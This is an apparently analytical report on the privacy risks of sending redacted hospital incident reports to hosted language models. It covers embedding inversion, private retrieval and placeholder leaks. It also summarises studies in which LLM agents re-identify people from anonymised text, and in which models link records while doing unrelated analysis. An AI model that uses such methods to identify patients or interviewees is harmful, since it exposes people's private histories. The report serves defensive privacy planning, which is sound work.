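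Utility is the average of ROUGE-L and a second similarity score. Deleting spans from the stored BBC articles scores 2.52 (0.92/0.365), and deleting them from the answers scores 5.70. The formula favours methods that hardly change the text, because their denominator is close to zero. The study's highest score, 13.43, was for the weakest setting of 1-Diffractor on BBC answers, which had a leakage score of 53.

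Deletion and placeholders remove the same spans, but on the stored BBC articles deletion had a leakage score of 8 and placeholders had a score of 36. The judge's instructions were to list placeholders among the private items in the answer, so it may have counted some of them as leaks and inflated the score.

More importantly for the hospital, the scores measure what a reader of the answers could learn. In the runs that redacted only the answer, OpenAI's models received every original document, so the scores from those runs don't measure exposure to the provider. The study also tests summarisation, not classification. Removing a name from a summary reduces its overlap with the original wording, but might not change a label.

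The study doesn't show how redaction affects the search either, because a filter restricted each search to the document under test. In the hospital's system, redaction could change which eight old reports go into the model's prompt.

### TRIP-RAG and the search for similar documents

Zhu, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured that effect and tried to reduce it in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*. Their method, TRIP-RAG, redacts the archive before indexing but masks only some of the entities (names, ages, drugs and similar items) that a recogniser finds. It gives each entity three scores.

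Marginal privacy risk is the amount by which masking the entity reduces the risk of the whole text. A small language model, trained on 200 annotated texts, estimates the risk $f$ of the text $T$ and of $T_e$, the same text with entity $e$ masked:

$$S_{\text{priv}}(e) = f(T) - f(T_e)$$

Knowledge divergence is the distance that masking the entity moves the text's embedding. For topical relevance, the software embeds the entity alone, as if someone had typed it into a search box, and measures how close it lies to the embedding of the full text. High values of these two scores suggest that the entity helps the search or the answer, so they count against masking it:

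$$\Psi(e) = S_{\text{priv}}(e) - 0.5\,S_{\text{relevance}}(e) - 0.4\,S_{\text{divergence}}(e)$$

TRIP-RAG masks an entity if its $\Psi$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose "Agnes Thorley" scores 0.6 for risk, 0.2 for relevance and 0.1 for divergence in one of the hospital's medication reports. Her name's $\Psi$ is then 0.46. If "warfarin" scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5, its $\Psi$ is −0.45. Zhu and colleagues used thresholds of about 0.05 for medical conversations and 0.27 for Enron emails. With either threshold, TRIP-RAG would mask the patient's name and keep the drug's.

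The search test ran the same queries against the original and redacted archives and measured how many documents appeared in both sets of results. The table shows this overlap for the top ten results, with the range across three embedding models. LPRAG is an earlier method that replaces entities using local differential privacy.

| Method | Medical conversations | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Masking every entity | 0.545–0.568 | 0.363–0.406 |
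| Paraphrasing | 0.205–0.266 | 0.348–0.466 |
| LPRAG | 0.478–0.513 | 0.452–0.559 |
| TRIP-RAG | 0.731–0.810 | 0.659–0.710 |

Masking every entity therefore replaced more than four of the ten nearest medical conversations with others, while TRIP-RAG replaced two or three. Zhu and colleagues put TRIP-RAG's loss at under 35 per cent, but with one embedding model the closest medical conversation stayed the same for 61.1 per cent of queries, a loss of 38.9 per cent.

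They also ran an attack that tries to extract private entities through the system's answers. TRIP-RAG lowered the leakage rate from 0.23 to 0.17 on the medical conversations and from 0.63 to 0.33 on the emails. They compare its protection to full masking, but their leakage table has no figure for full masking. The provider would also see every entity that TRIP-RAG keeps, and an entity such as a rare drug can help identify a patient.

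Redaction can change which neighbours a search retrieves without making them worse for classification. A search on the original text might fetch a report because it mentions the same ward, and redaction could remove that distraction. The hospital needs to know whether the new neighbours still have the right labels. It can find out by running the neighbour vote from *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* on its labelled reports, once on the original text and once on the redacted text. With a local embedding model, this test sends nothing to a provider.

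### How redaction changes classification accuracy

Early experiments found that anonymising text caused almost no loss of accuracy. In *Textwash* (2022), it lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier from 92.82 to 91.98 per cent. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) found that several ways of replacing names gave similar results, and plausibly attributes this to sentiment depending mostly on positive and negative words rather than names.

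Classifiers can also still predict labels that depend on the facts of a case after redaction. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, trained three classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then tested them on redacted cases. The cases had 86 private entities on average. On the original text, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.86. Typed placeholders lowered the scores by at most 0.02, and random strings or rows of Xs by at most 0.03. All the classifiers did worse on cases with many entities, which were longer, but redaction lowered their scores by about the same amount there.

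In *Tau-Eval*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses on some tasks. They trained classifiers on original texts and tested them on texts redacted by Presidio or by one of eight language models. The table gives F1 (%) for toxic comments and hate speech, and accuracy (%) for the other tasks.

| Task | Original | Presidio | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.2 | 95.1 | 93.7–95.6 |
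| Toxic comments | 75.6 | 75.7 | 53.2–69.4 |
| Hate speech | 83.0 | 80.0 | 41.6–57.5 |
| Inference from clinical statements | 66.3 | 66.1 | 51.6–65.3 |
| Fraudulent emails | 99.7 | 97.1 | 92.0–98.8 |
| Fake news | 98.5 | 97.9 | 77.1–94.8 |

Presidio preserved accuracy partly by redacting less. On a synthetic test set it masked 66.4 per cent of the identifiers, while the language models masked between 95 and 99 per cent. But the removal of identifiers can't easily explain a fall from 83.0 to 41.6 on hate speech. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that safety training discouraged the models from reproducing harmful language, so they removed the words the classifier needed. The hospital's violence category could suffer in the same way if a language model rewrote "he said he would kill her" as "he made a remark". A redactor that only marks spans, leaving software to replace them, can't reword the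 rest of the sentence.

The form of the replacement also affects the result. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested existing models on 400 German clinical letters. A model that classified the sections of the letters scored 0.749 on the original text, 0.038 lower with placeholders and 0.072 lower with surrogates. Surrogates worked better for finding names. An entity recogniser's results on surrogate text had an agreement of 0.611 with its results on the original, compared with 0.004 for placeholders, because it never recognised [PERSON] as a name. Classification is closer to the section task, which favours placeholders, but the difference is small and comes from one collection.

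Maier and colleagues also show that very high recall can mean masking harmless words. They combined 13 detectors and masked everything that any of them flagged. In the clinical letters, this left only one of 2,800 mentions of people unmasked, but it also masked about 13 per cent of the harmless words. Counting other identifiers, 9.5 per cent of the letters still contained at least one that was unmasked. Real letters may be harder to redact, because the researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified.

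Masking too much can make classification less accurate when the label depends on numbers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate from transcripts of company earnings calls whether a firm's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than those from anonymised versions. When the researchers restored one kind of entity at a time, restoring numbers or the names of companies and people recovered the most information, but neither recovered all of it.

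Wu and colleagues then asked the model to quote its evidence for each assessment. They attribute about 41 per cent of the loss to evidence that disappeared or to the model picking a different passage, and the remaining 59 per cent to the model quoting the same passage but rating its risk differently. A plan to lay off 10,000 people can be a bad sign for a struggling retailer and a good one for a profitable technology company, but the model can't distinguish the two cases once the name and the number are gone. In the hospital's archive, redacting a report of a tenfold overdose might similarly remove the two doses that show the error. The redactor should therefore remove patient numbers and telephone numbers but keep doses and waiting times.

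Work on scanned documents supports this kind of targeted redaction. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that replacing only the sensitive areas of a page had almost no effect on classification. Black boxes reduced accuracy in an earlier study, and the 2026 paper attributes the difference to boxes that covered too much of the page.

None of these experiments tests a prompt with eight redacted examples and their labels. Results could be better than those of Loiseau and Saha, whose classifiers were trained on original text and given placeholders only in the test, because the prompt would include examples of how placeholders appear alongside each label. Results could also be worse if redaction makes the search return less useful examples. The hospital would have to measure both effects together, which it can do with a local model before it sends anything out.

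### Turning embeddings back into text

An external embedding service receives the text itself. The hospital could store only embeddings and report numbers in a hosted vector database and keep the reports on its own machines, but an embedding can reveal part of the text it represents.

Recovering text from an embedding is called inversion. Attacks published in 2020 could recover an unordered set of words from a sentence's embedding, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026). Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, recovers whole sentences. One model guesses the text. The software embeds the guess and compares the result with the target embedding, and a second model uses the difference to correct the guess. After several rounds of correction, Vec2Text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly in its best reported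 setting.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models. It used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, and ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when checking for exact matches.

| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
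| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |

Bodea and colleagues used the OpenAI model in the table. An attacker only needs to be able to embed their own texts with the model, and doesn't need access to its inner workings. The attack models for each commercial service took about two and a half days to train on five graphics processors, which many organisations could afford.

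The figure of 47.4 per cent doesn't transfer directly to the hospital's archive. The health-related texts were short requests written for a chatbot, about a tenth as long as a 120-word incident report, and formulaic phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, or how much a model could guess without the embedding. But a reconstruction that gets half the words wrong can still reveal that a patient fell, or that two boards are about to sign something.

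*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting a record from a database may not delete its embedding. ChromaDB only marked the record as deleted and left the embedding in a file on disk, where someone with access to the storage or a backup could read it. The researchers ran Vec2Text on deleted embeddings to measure how many particular details could be recovered. They recovered 25.5 per cent of personal names and 46.4 per cent of places from 98 Wikipedia biographies, and 49.9 per cent of surnames from 1,000 synthetic clinical records.

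Some of those hits could be guesses, because common names and places turn up in any plausible text. To check, Chakraborttii and colleagues looked at 50 deleted records whose names and places didn't appear in any remaining record, and recovered something from nine of them. The attack worked much less well on real intensive-care notes, where the reconstructions had almost no wording in common with the originals. But the attack model had not been trained on clinical shorthand, so this result may reflect the attack's limits more than the safety of clinical embeddings, and an attacker who trained on similar notes could do better.

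Redacting before indexing reduces the risk because a name removed before embedding can't be recovered from the embedding, though the rest of the report still can be. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the stored embeddings and destroying the key when a record must be deleted, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. This protects deleted records but not those the database still needs for searching.

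Some other defences are weaker than they look. One proposal multiplies all the embeddings by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every embedding to length one. Another common defence adds random noise, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack designed for noisy embeddings that doesn't need access to clean ones. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that noise which defeats Vec2Text will defeat later attacks.

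The hospital's archive is small, so it has the simpler option of running the embedding model and the search locally. Only the prompt then needs protection. Five thousand embeddings of 384 four-byte numbers take up less than eight megabytes, and an ordinary computer can compare a new report with all of them almost instantly.

### RemoteRAG

A local search isn't possible when another organisation holds the archive. The hospital would have this problem if it searched a national collection of incident reports hosted by an outside company. *RemoteRAG* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for users who want to hide their queries when searching documents in the cloud.

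The user embeds the query on their own computer and adds a random vector before sending it. The vector can point in any direction, and its average length is $n/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of values in the embedding. The cloud then finds the documents closest to this noisy embedding. Because noise could push the right documents down the ranking, the user asks for a longer list than they need, and the software calculates its length from the amount of noise. In the tests, the list always contained every document that a search without noise would have returned.

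Next, the user sends an encrypted copy of the exact embedding. Without decrypting the embedding, the cloud can calculate its distance from each document on the list. The user decrypts these distances to find the closest documents, then requests those documents, with a further cryptographic step if the choice of documents would reveal too much about the query.

Narrowing the archive to a short list first makes the encrypted search practical. With an archive of a million documents and a list of 160, a search took 0.67 seconds and used 47 kilobytes of data. Comparing the encrypted query with the entire archive took 2.72 hours and used 1.43 gigabytes.

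The noise satisfies a form of metric differential privacy, in which the protection between two queries falls as the distance between their embeddings grows. For a randomised procedure $K$, two embeddings $x$ and $x'$, and any noisy result $y$,

$$\ln \frac{\Pr[K(x) = y]}{\Pr[K(x') = y]} \le \varepsilon\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

This guarantee is very weak at practical settings. With 768-number embeddings and noise of average length 0.03, $\varepsilon$ is 25,600. For two queries only 0.03 apart, the definition allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{768}$, which rules out almost nothing. The case for the method therefore depends on its tests against real attacks.

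Cheng and colleagues tested the method against Vec2Text, scoring the match between the original query and its reconstruction on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was about 50 without noise, about 30 with noise of length 0.03, and about 10 with noise of length 0.2. At 0.03, the setting used for the fast search, the cloud could still recover part of the query. At 0.2 the attack failed, but the list of candidates became too long to be practical.

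Even with perfect noise, the cloud provider could still see which 160 documents are on the list, and if most of them describe falls, the query probably does too. The user also has to run the same embedding model as the cloud, so the method doesn't work if that model is available only as a service. The method protects only the search, not any prompt that the hospital later sends to an outside language model.

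## Identifying people from what redaction leaves

Even a redactor that removed every name, number and date would leave most of an incident report in place. The provider might still read that a rare type of infusion pump failed during a night shift on the kidney ward, and that the patient was in her seventies. Together, these details might identify her even though none of them does so alone.

### How ordinary details combine

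Suppose the hospital treats 40,000 patients a year. The table shows how many of them would still fit the report as each detail is added, if the details are independent.

| Detail | Share of patients it fits | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 40,000 |
| Night shift | 1 in 3 | 13,333 |
| Ward | 1 in 20 | 667 |
| Age band | 1 in 10 | 67 |
| Rare device | 1 in 50 | 1.3 |

The last figure is an average, because some combinations this rare fit nobody and others fit several people. This combination fits at least one patient, since there is a report about her. The expected number of other patients who fit it, $\lambda$, is also about 1.3, and the chance that she is the only match is roughly

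$$e^{-\lambda} \approx 0.26$$

Someone who picked one of the matching patients at random would be right with probability $(1 - e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$, or about 55 per cent. One more detail that fits a tenth of patients would raise the chance of a unique match to 88 per cent and the chance of a correct guess to 94 per cent.

### Correlated details and details that outsiders can't check

Real details are rarely independent. If the hospital uses the rare device only on this ward, anyone who knows about the device already knows the ward, so about 27 patients fit the report instead of 1.3. Correlation can also make a combination rarer. If nearly everyone with the device is over 70, a patient in her twenties may be the only one her age who has it.

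The calculation also assumes that the observer can look up all four details, but how far a detail narrows the search depends on what the observer can compare it with. A member of staff could check all four in the hospital's records, but the provider has no list of who was on the ward or who had the device. If the provider could check only the age band, 4,000 patients would remain. But if a local newspaper once interviewed the woman who kept the lighthouse, the provider wouldn't need any hospital records.

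The hospital can avoid the independence assumption by counting how many of its patients fit each redacted report. This count gives a cautious estimate of how well the provider could identify patients from the kind of details hospitals record, because it assumes the provider has access to the hospital's own records. It won't account for the lighthouse detail unless someone has recorded her former job.

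A reader can also infer redacted details from other details that correlate with them. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) redacted 222,949 clinical notes from a New York hospital with a standard program. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note, including sex, home borough and type of insurance. The model predicted sex with more than 99.7 per cent accuracy. For borough, guessing would score 50 and perfect prediction 100. The model scored 82.8 on the original notes and 78.4 on the redacted ones, so redaction had removed little of the information about where patients lived. It scored 58.6 when given only the diagnosis.

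Jiang and colleagues then matched the predictions against a full list of patients and picked one at random from those who fitted. At best, this found the right person 0.34 per cent of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value of each fact. If that rate applied to an archive of 5,000 reports about different patients, the method would identify 17 of them. The provider would do worse with the same method because it lacks the patient list. Jiang and colleagues expect a determined attacker to do better by searching the web for more distinctive details, but their experiment did not test this.

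### Two old attacks repeated with language models

Linking anonymous records to people used to take expert work on each dataset. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents, language models that can use tools over many steps, could do it from plain instructions. They began with two well-known cases.

Netflix once published customers' film ratings without their names, and researchers showed that a few known ratings could identify a customer's record. Ko and colleagues gave each agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings by one target, after slightly altering the dates and some of the scores. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79.2 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3 per cent of the time. The original hand-built method succeeded 56.0 per cent of the time when it allowed dates to differ by 14 days and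 60.2 per cent when it allowed 21. The 21-day result is the fairer comparison because the altered dates could be up to 21 days out. With eight ratings, all the methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5 therefore had a large advantage only when it had few ratings to work with, but neither agent needed a specially designed matching method.

The other case was AOL's release of its users' search histories in 2006. Here the agent had no list of candidates, so it had to profile each user from their searches and look for a matching person on the web. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 of the 40, the agent named someone whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case, a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few venues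 together pointed to a single person. The researchers chose histories that were rich in clues, so the agent should not be expected to identify a quarter of ordinary users.

### Searching among thousands of people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested identification on a larger scale, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They gave an agent with web search a description of each user, with links, names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

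Lermen and colleagues next started from LinkedIn profiles and had a system of several models look for the same people's Hacker News accounts. The system could decline to answer, and they set its confidence threshold so that 90 per cent of its answers were right. It found the right account for 68.3 per cent of people when searching 1,000 accounts and 55.2 per cent when searching 89,000. They project about 45 per cent for a million accounts.

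A large crowd therefore protects people less than one might expect, because each independent detail divides the number of candidates. Two such details that each fit one person in ten offset a hundredfold increase in the crowd.

The amount each person had written made a larger difference. Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. The share of users they identified rose from 3.1 per cent when the two sets had one film in common to 48.1 per cent when they had ten or more. A 120-word incident report contains far less than years of forum posts, but a patient with a long stay may appear in many reports.

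The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably revealed more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the share of users identified. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to other people, because a well-calibrated system should make no guess when there is little evidence.

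### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details redacted. These interviews are closer to the hospital's problem because real people gave the answers and the text had already been redacted to hide their identities.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned the scientist's published work. A model with web search found the work in six of those. Some of these works were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The scientists' descriptions of their projects acted as quasi-identifiers. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that it considered the redaction "an additional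 courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Ko and colleagues then also identified six scientists from the same interviews, and Lermen and colleagues identified nine of the 33 they tried to identify. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees' real names, so all these counts depend on the researchers' judgement of the evidence.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They found 43 (3.4 per cent), and the rate was higher among scientists than among other workers. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53, including cases where the evidence led only to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. After they masked those 53 with Presidio, three models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them, compared with at most seven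 after the team's best rewriting method.

The overall rate of 3.4 per cent is probably a better guide for most organisations than Li's six out of 24, because scientists publish detailed accounts of their work. Everyday conversations may also reveal less than interviews do. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own group, it identified one person.

### AGENTDOXX

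Wen and Li needed transcripts with known answers to measure accuracy properly. They chose 822 people who had taken public questions on Reddit under their real identities and had linked to web pages about themselves. One language model extracted details from those pages, and another used the details to write an imaginary interview with each person about AI at work. Wen and Li instructed the second model to hint at direct identifiers without stating them, and reviewers removed any that still appeared. People who saw a mixture of these interviews and real ones classified them correctly 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

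Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings for reasoning and web search, and told each one to identify the interviewee. They blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the interviewees. The best five configurations correctly named 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash respectively, which people can run without any provider's safeguards because the weights are public.

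Finding a page that named the interviewee was harder than recognising them from it. When the name appeared in a search result, the model gave the correct answer 91.2 per cent of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53.3 per cent of the transcripts.

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the interviewees without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Turning off web search therefore doesn't protect people with a large public presence. It should protect most patients much better, because a model is unlikely to have learned anything about them.

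The models' confidence ratings made the attack more useful. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18.2 to 44.6 per cent of all suggested names were correct. Among the names the models rated with high or very high confidence, 89.4 to 96.7 per cent were correct. Someone with a large archive could keep only these. A wrong name can also do harm by attaching a patient's history to a stranger.

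Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask 143 of the transcripts and repeated the attack with 12 configurations. The table shows the percentage of people identified with some of these configurations.

| Configuration | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra-high reasoning | 95.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with search | 42.0 | 26.6 |
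| GPT-4.1 Mini without search | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 75.1 | 62.0 |

At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the masked transcripts. Kimi K3 reached that figure alone, so the result doesn't depend on having 12 attempts.

The 85.3 per cent comes from a sample that included only transcripts that at least one configuration had identified before masking. The full collection had 506 such transcripts out of 822. If masking worked as well on all 506 as it did on the sample, about 53 per cent of the 822 people would remain identifiable. This estimate is rough because Wen and Li deliberately mixed easy and hard cases in the sample.

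Presidio changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, because the transcripts had already lost most of their direct identifiers. The experiment therefore shows how much identifying information lies in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time.

Finally, all the interviewees had public pages, which supplied the details in the interviews. Most patients have no page that mentions their ward or infusion pump. On average, a configuration in the study confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors, perhaps because a professor's research area and publications are more distinctive than a list of films with large casts. In the hospital's reports, senior doctors with online profiles may be easier to identify than the patients they treat.

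### Identification during ordinary tasks

In all the attacks so far, researchers asked the model to identify someone, whereas a user classifying text asks only for a label. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether models also identify people while doing another task.

Each case has two tables of ten records. One table is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five features, two of which are distinctive enough to reveal the match. Ko and colleagues kept the tables the same and changed the request. In one version, the user asks for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another, the user asks for anyone who appears in both tables, and in a third, the user asks for a particular person's anonymous record. The results table shows how often each model identified the right person across 60 cases.

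| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The ordinary analyses required information from both tables, so it was often natural to match the records. A model has much less reason to match records when it is sorting a report into one of six categories. But a retrieval-augmented prompt puts nine similar reports together, and two of them may concern the same patient. If one mentions the lighthouse and the other mentions her age and the device, the two together reveal more about her than either does alone.

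Instructing the models not to link records reduced identification during ordinary analysis to between 0 and 7 per cent and lowered their task-completion scores by 5 to 10 percentage points. The hospital could add a similar instruction to its prompts and measure the effect on accuracy, but this would not stop someone from identifying people by analysing the stored text later.

### What a provider could do with the prompts

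These experiments show what a provider could do, not what it intends to do. A provider that tried to identify its customers' patients would risk lost contracts, a damaged reputation and legal action. In a plain classification call, the model may also have no search tool, and the hospital receives only a one-word label, such as "equipment", even if the model recognises a patient.

The greater risk comes from prompts that the provider keeps. Anyone who obtained them could analyze them separately, using web search and a model of their choice. At the costs reported by Li and by Lermen and colleagues, trying to identify someone in each of 5,000 reports would cost about $2,500 to $20,000. The analyst could also group reports that seem to concern the same patient, even across prompts, before searching for her.

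Refusals by the model offer limited protection against this. When Wen and Li added an instruction to protect privacy, average accuracy on the 143 unmasked transcripts fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the responses that gave no name, the model had already retrieved the correct name during its search, so anyone who can read the search records would have it. An analyst could also leave out the instruction or use an open-weight model. Providers could watch for misuse of their own services, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because each step can look like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

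Stored text can also become easier to identify over time. Li points out that more of the scientists may become identifiable as they publish the work they described. For the hospital, an inquest or a lawsuit could make an incident public two years after the provider received the report. The public account might name the patient and describe the same pump, ward and night shift. Someone with the old prompt could then match the two and learn whatever else the report contained. Deleting the prompt removes this risk only if copies in logs and backups are deleted too.

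### Companies and projects

The same reasoning applies to secrets about organisations. In a study of how anonymising company earnings calls affects forecasts made from them, Wu and colleagues also checked whether it hid the companies. An entity recogniser replaced names, places, dates and figures with placeholders, but GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9 per cent of the firms. After a language model had repeatedly masked and paraphrased the calls, GPT-4o-mini could name 9.0 per cent. The calls were newer than its training data, so it must have identified the firms from earlier information about their business. Earnings calls are long, averaging about 9,500 tokens, and a short incident report gives a model much less information.

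Models can still identify a company from shorter texts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested whether models can predict share prices from news. The researchers hid names, dates and share prices but kept figures such as revenue and earnings, because those were the news. A separate scan found leftover names in fewer than half a per cent of the texts. Even so, all six commercial models they checked recognised the hidden company at rates far above a limit set in advance. The researchers conclude that masking can't hide a company whose news is distinctive.

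Projects can be just as distinctive. Li found the scientists through their projects, and someone with the hospital's prompts could recognise a confidential drug trial in the same way. The disease, the dosing schedule and the type of ward might match only one entry in a public register of trials. A report about a dosing error could then reveal that the trial was having problems, even if it named neither the drug nor the manufacturer.

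Organisations are also easier to single out than patients because there are fewer of them. In a country with 200 hospitals, two independent details that each fit one hospital in 15 would leave about one hospital. The provider may need even less to learn about the merger, because it knows which customer's account sent the prompt. If the account identifies one of the two hospitals, "across the river" may leave only one candidate for the other.

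## Information in lengths, placeholders and retrieved examples

Besides the words that remain after redaction, the provider can learn from the length of a mask, the type of a placeholder, a nurse's writing style, or the old reports that the search selects. The hospital can close some of these leaks without making classification worse, but others carry information that the classifier needs.

### Masks that keep a word's length

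Suppose the redactor replaces each letter of a nurse's surname with an X, so the provider receives 11 Xs. If the ward's web page lists 40 staff and only two of them have 11-letter surnames, the provider has an even chance of guessing which one is the nurse.

The length of most surnames reveals less, because more people have a surname of that length. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) calculated in *Story Beyond the Eye* that the number of letters in an American surname supplies 2.9 bits of information on average, which cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 7.5. That would leave about 20,000 candidates from their list of 151,671 surnames, or about five from a staff list of 40.

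Masks that preserve a format also reveal information. "01632 XXXXXX" shows the area code of the patient's son. If only a neighbouring hospital uses patient numbers that begin with a letter, a mask that keeps the letter shows that the patient came from there.

Methods that replace a text word by word, such as 1-Diffractor, also keep exactly the same number of words, so an unusually long report still stands out (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025, *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*).

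A fixed placeholder such as [NAME] hides the length and format of the text it replaces. In the *Redakto* experiments on court cases, typed placeholders preserved accuracy about as well as rows of Xs, so the hospital has no reason to prefer the Xs.

### Redacted PDFs

Some of the hospital's old reports might be PDFs in which staff covered names with black boxes. A box can leave the text underneath it in the file, where anyone can copy it. Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools and found that two left the text in this way. In an archive of about 10 million American court documents, they found 710 files containing 6,541 names that readers could still copy.

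In December 2025, news reports such as the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* described people recovering text from US Justice Department documents by copying and pasting it. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, traced the examples he checked to older files, including court exhibits. In a sample of the 4,085 PDFs that the department released on 19 December, he found no recoverable text under the black boxes.

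Software that turns a PDF into plain text for a prompt reads the same hidden text layer that copying and pasting does, so it would ignore the black boxes and send the names to the provider. The hospital should therefore extract the text first and redact it afterwards.

Even when a tool deletes a name from a PDF, the file may still record the exact width of the gap. Most fonts give letters different widths, so only some names fit. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, but few other words match them.

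PDFs saved from Microsoft Word contain another clue to a redacted name. Word's letter widths differ slightly from the font's, and it corrects the accumulated error with tiny shifts along each line. The shifts after a name therefore depend on its letters, and many redaction tools leave these shifts in place. Bland and colleagues simulated redacting surnames in newspaper text and calculated how often someone who knew each surname's frequency would guess correctly.

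| Information left in the PDF | Times New Roman | Arial | Calibri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the gap | 28% | 28% | 66% |
| Width and shifts, Word 2007–2016 | 59% | 58% | 81% |
| Width and shifts, Word 2019–2021 | 53% | 51% | 79% |

Real documents were harder to attack. Bland and colleagues tried to recover 769 redacted names in American government files and narrowed only three to a single candidate, but they started from a dictionary of about seven million entries. In the files obtained under freedom of information law, redacted names with any match had a median of 494 candidates, or about one dictionary entry in 14,000. At that rate, an attacker with a staff list of 40 would usually be left with only the right name.

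Plain text contains no letter positions, so this leak reaches the provider only if the hospital uploads the PDFs themselves. Converting the pages to images removes hidden text but still shows the width of the gap. In one test, converting to an image at 300 dots per inch reduced the leak from about 11 bits to 8. Bland and colleagues consider it safest to follow the US National Security Agency's advice and replace the name in the original document before making the PDF.

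### What typed placeholders reveal

A provider learns little from [NAME], but more specific placeholders can reveal confidential information. If a report contains [SOLICITOR], [CLAIM_NUMBER] and [COURT_DATE], the hospital is probably in a legal dispute. [HIV_MEDICATION] reveals the patient's diagnosis even though it hides the name of the drug.

The number of placeholders can also reveal information. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a man asks a doctor whether any of three named products would help him and his wife conceive. Full masking replaces each product with "a medication" and hides his age and sex. A reader can still tell that the couple are having trouble conceiving and that he is considering three treatments.

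Replacing every redacted item with the same marker, such as [REDACTED], hides the items' types but not how many there are. Merging adjacent markers hides some of the counts too. But the classifier may need the types, since [MEDICATION] next to [DOSE] suggests a medication incident. The provider learns the incident's category because its model chooses the label, so a placeholder no more specific than the labels reveals little extra. By this standard, [MEDICATION] is acceptable in a medication report but [HIV_MEDICATION] isn't.

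Arunagiri and colleagues gave redacted documents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked it to reconstruct the missing text, and calculated the share of redacted tokens it recovered. The hospital could run a similar test with a local model, once with typed placeholders and once with a single marker. If the model recovered much more with the typed placeholders, the types would be helping an attacker.

### Pseudonyms that stay the same

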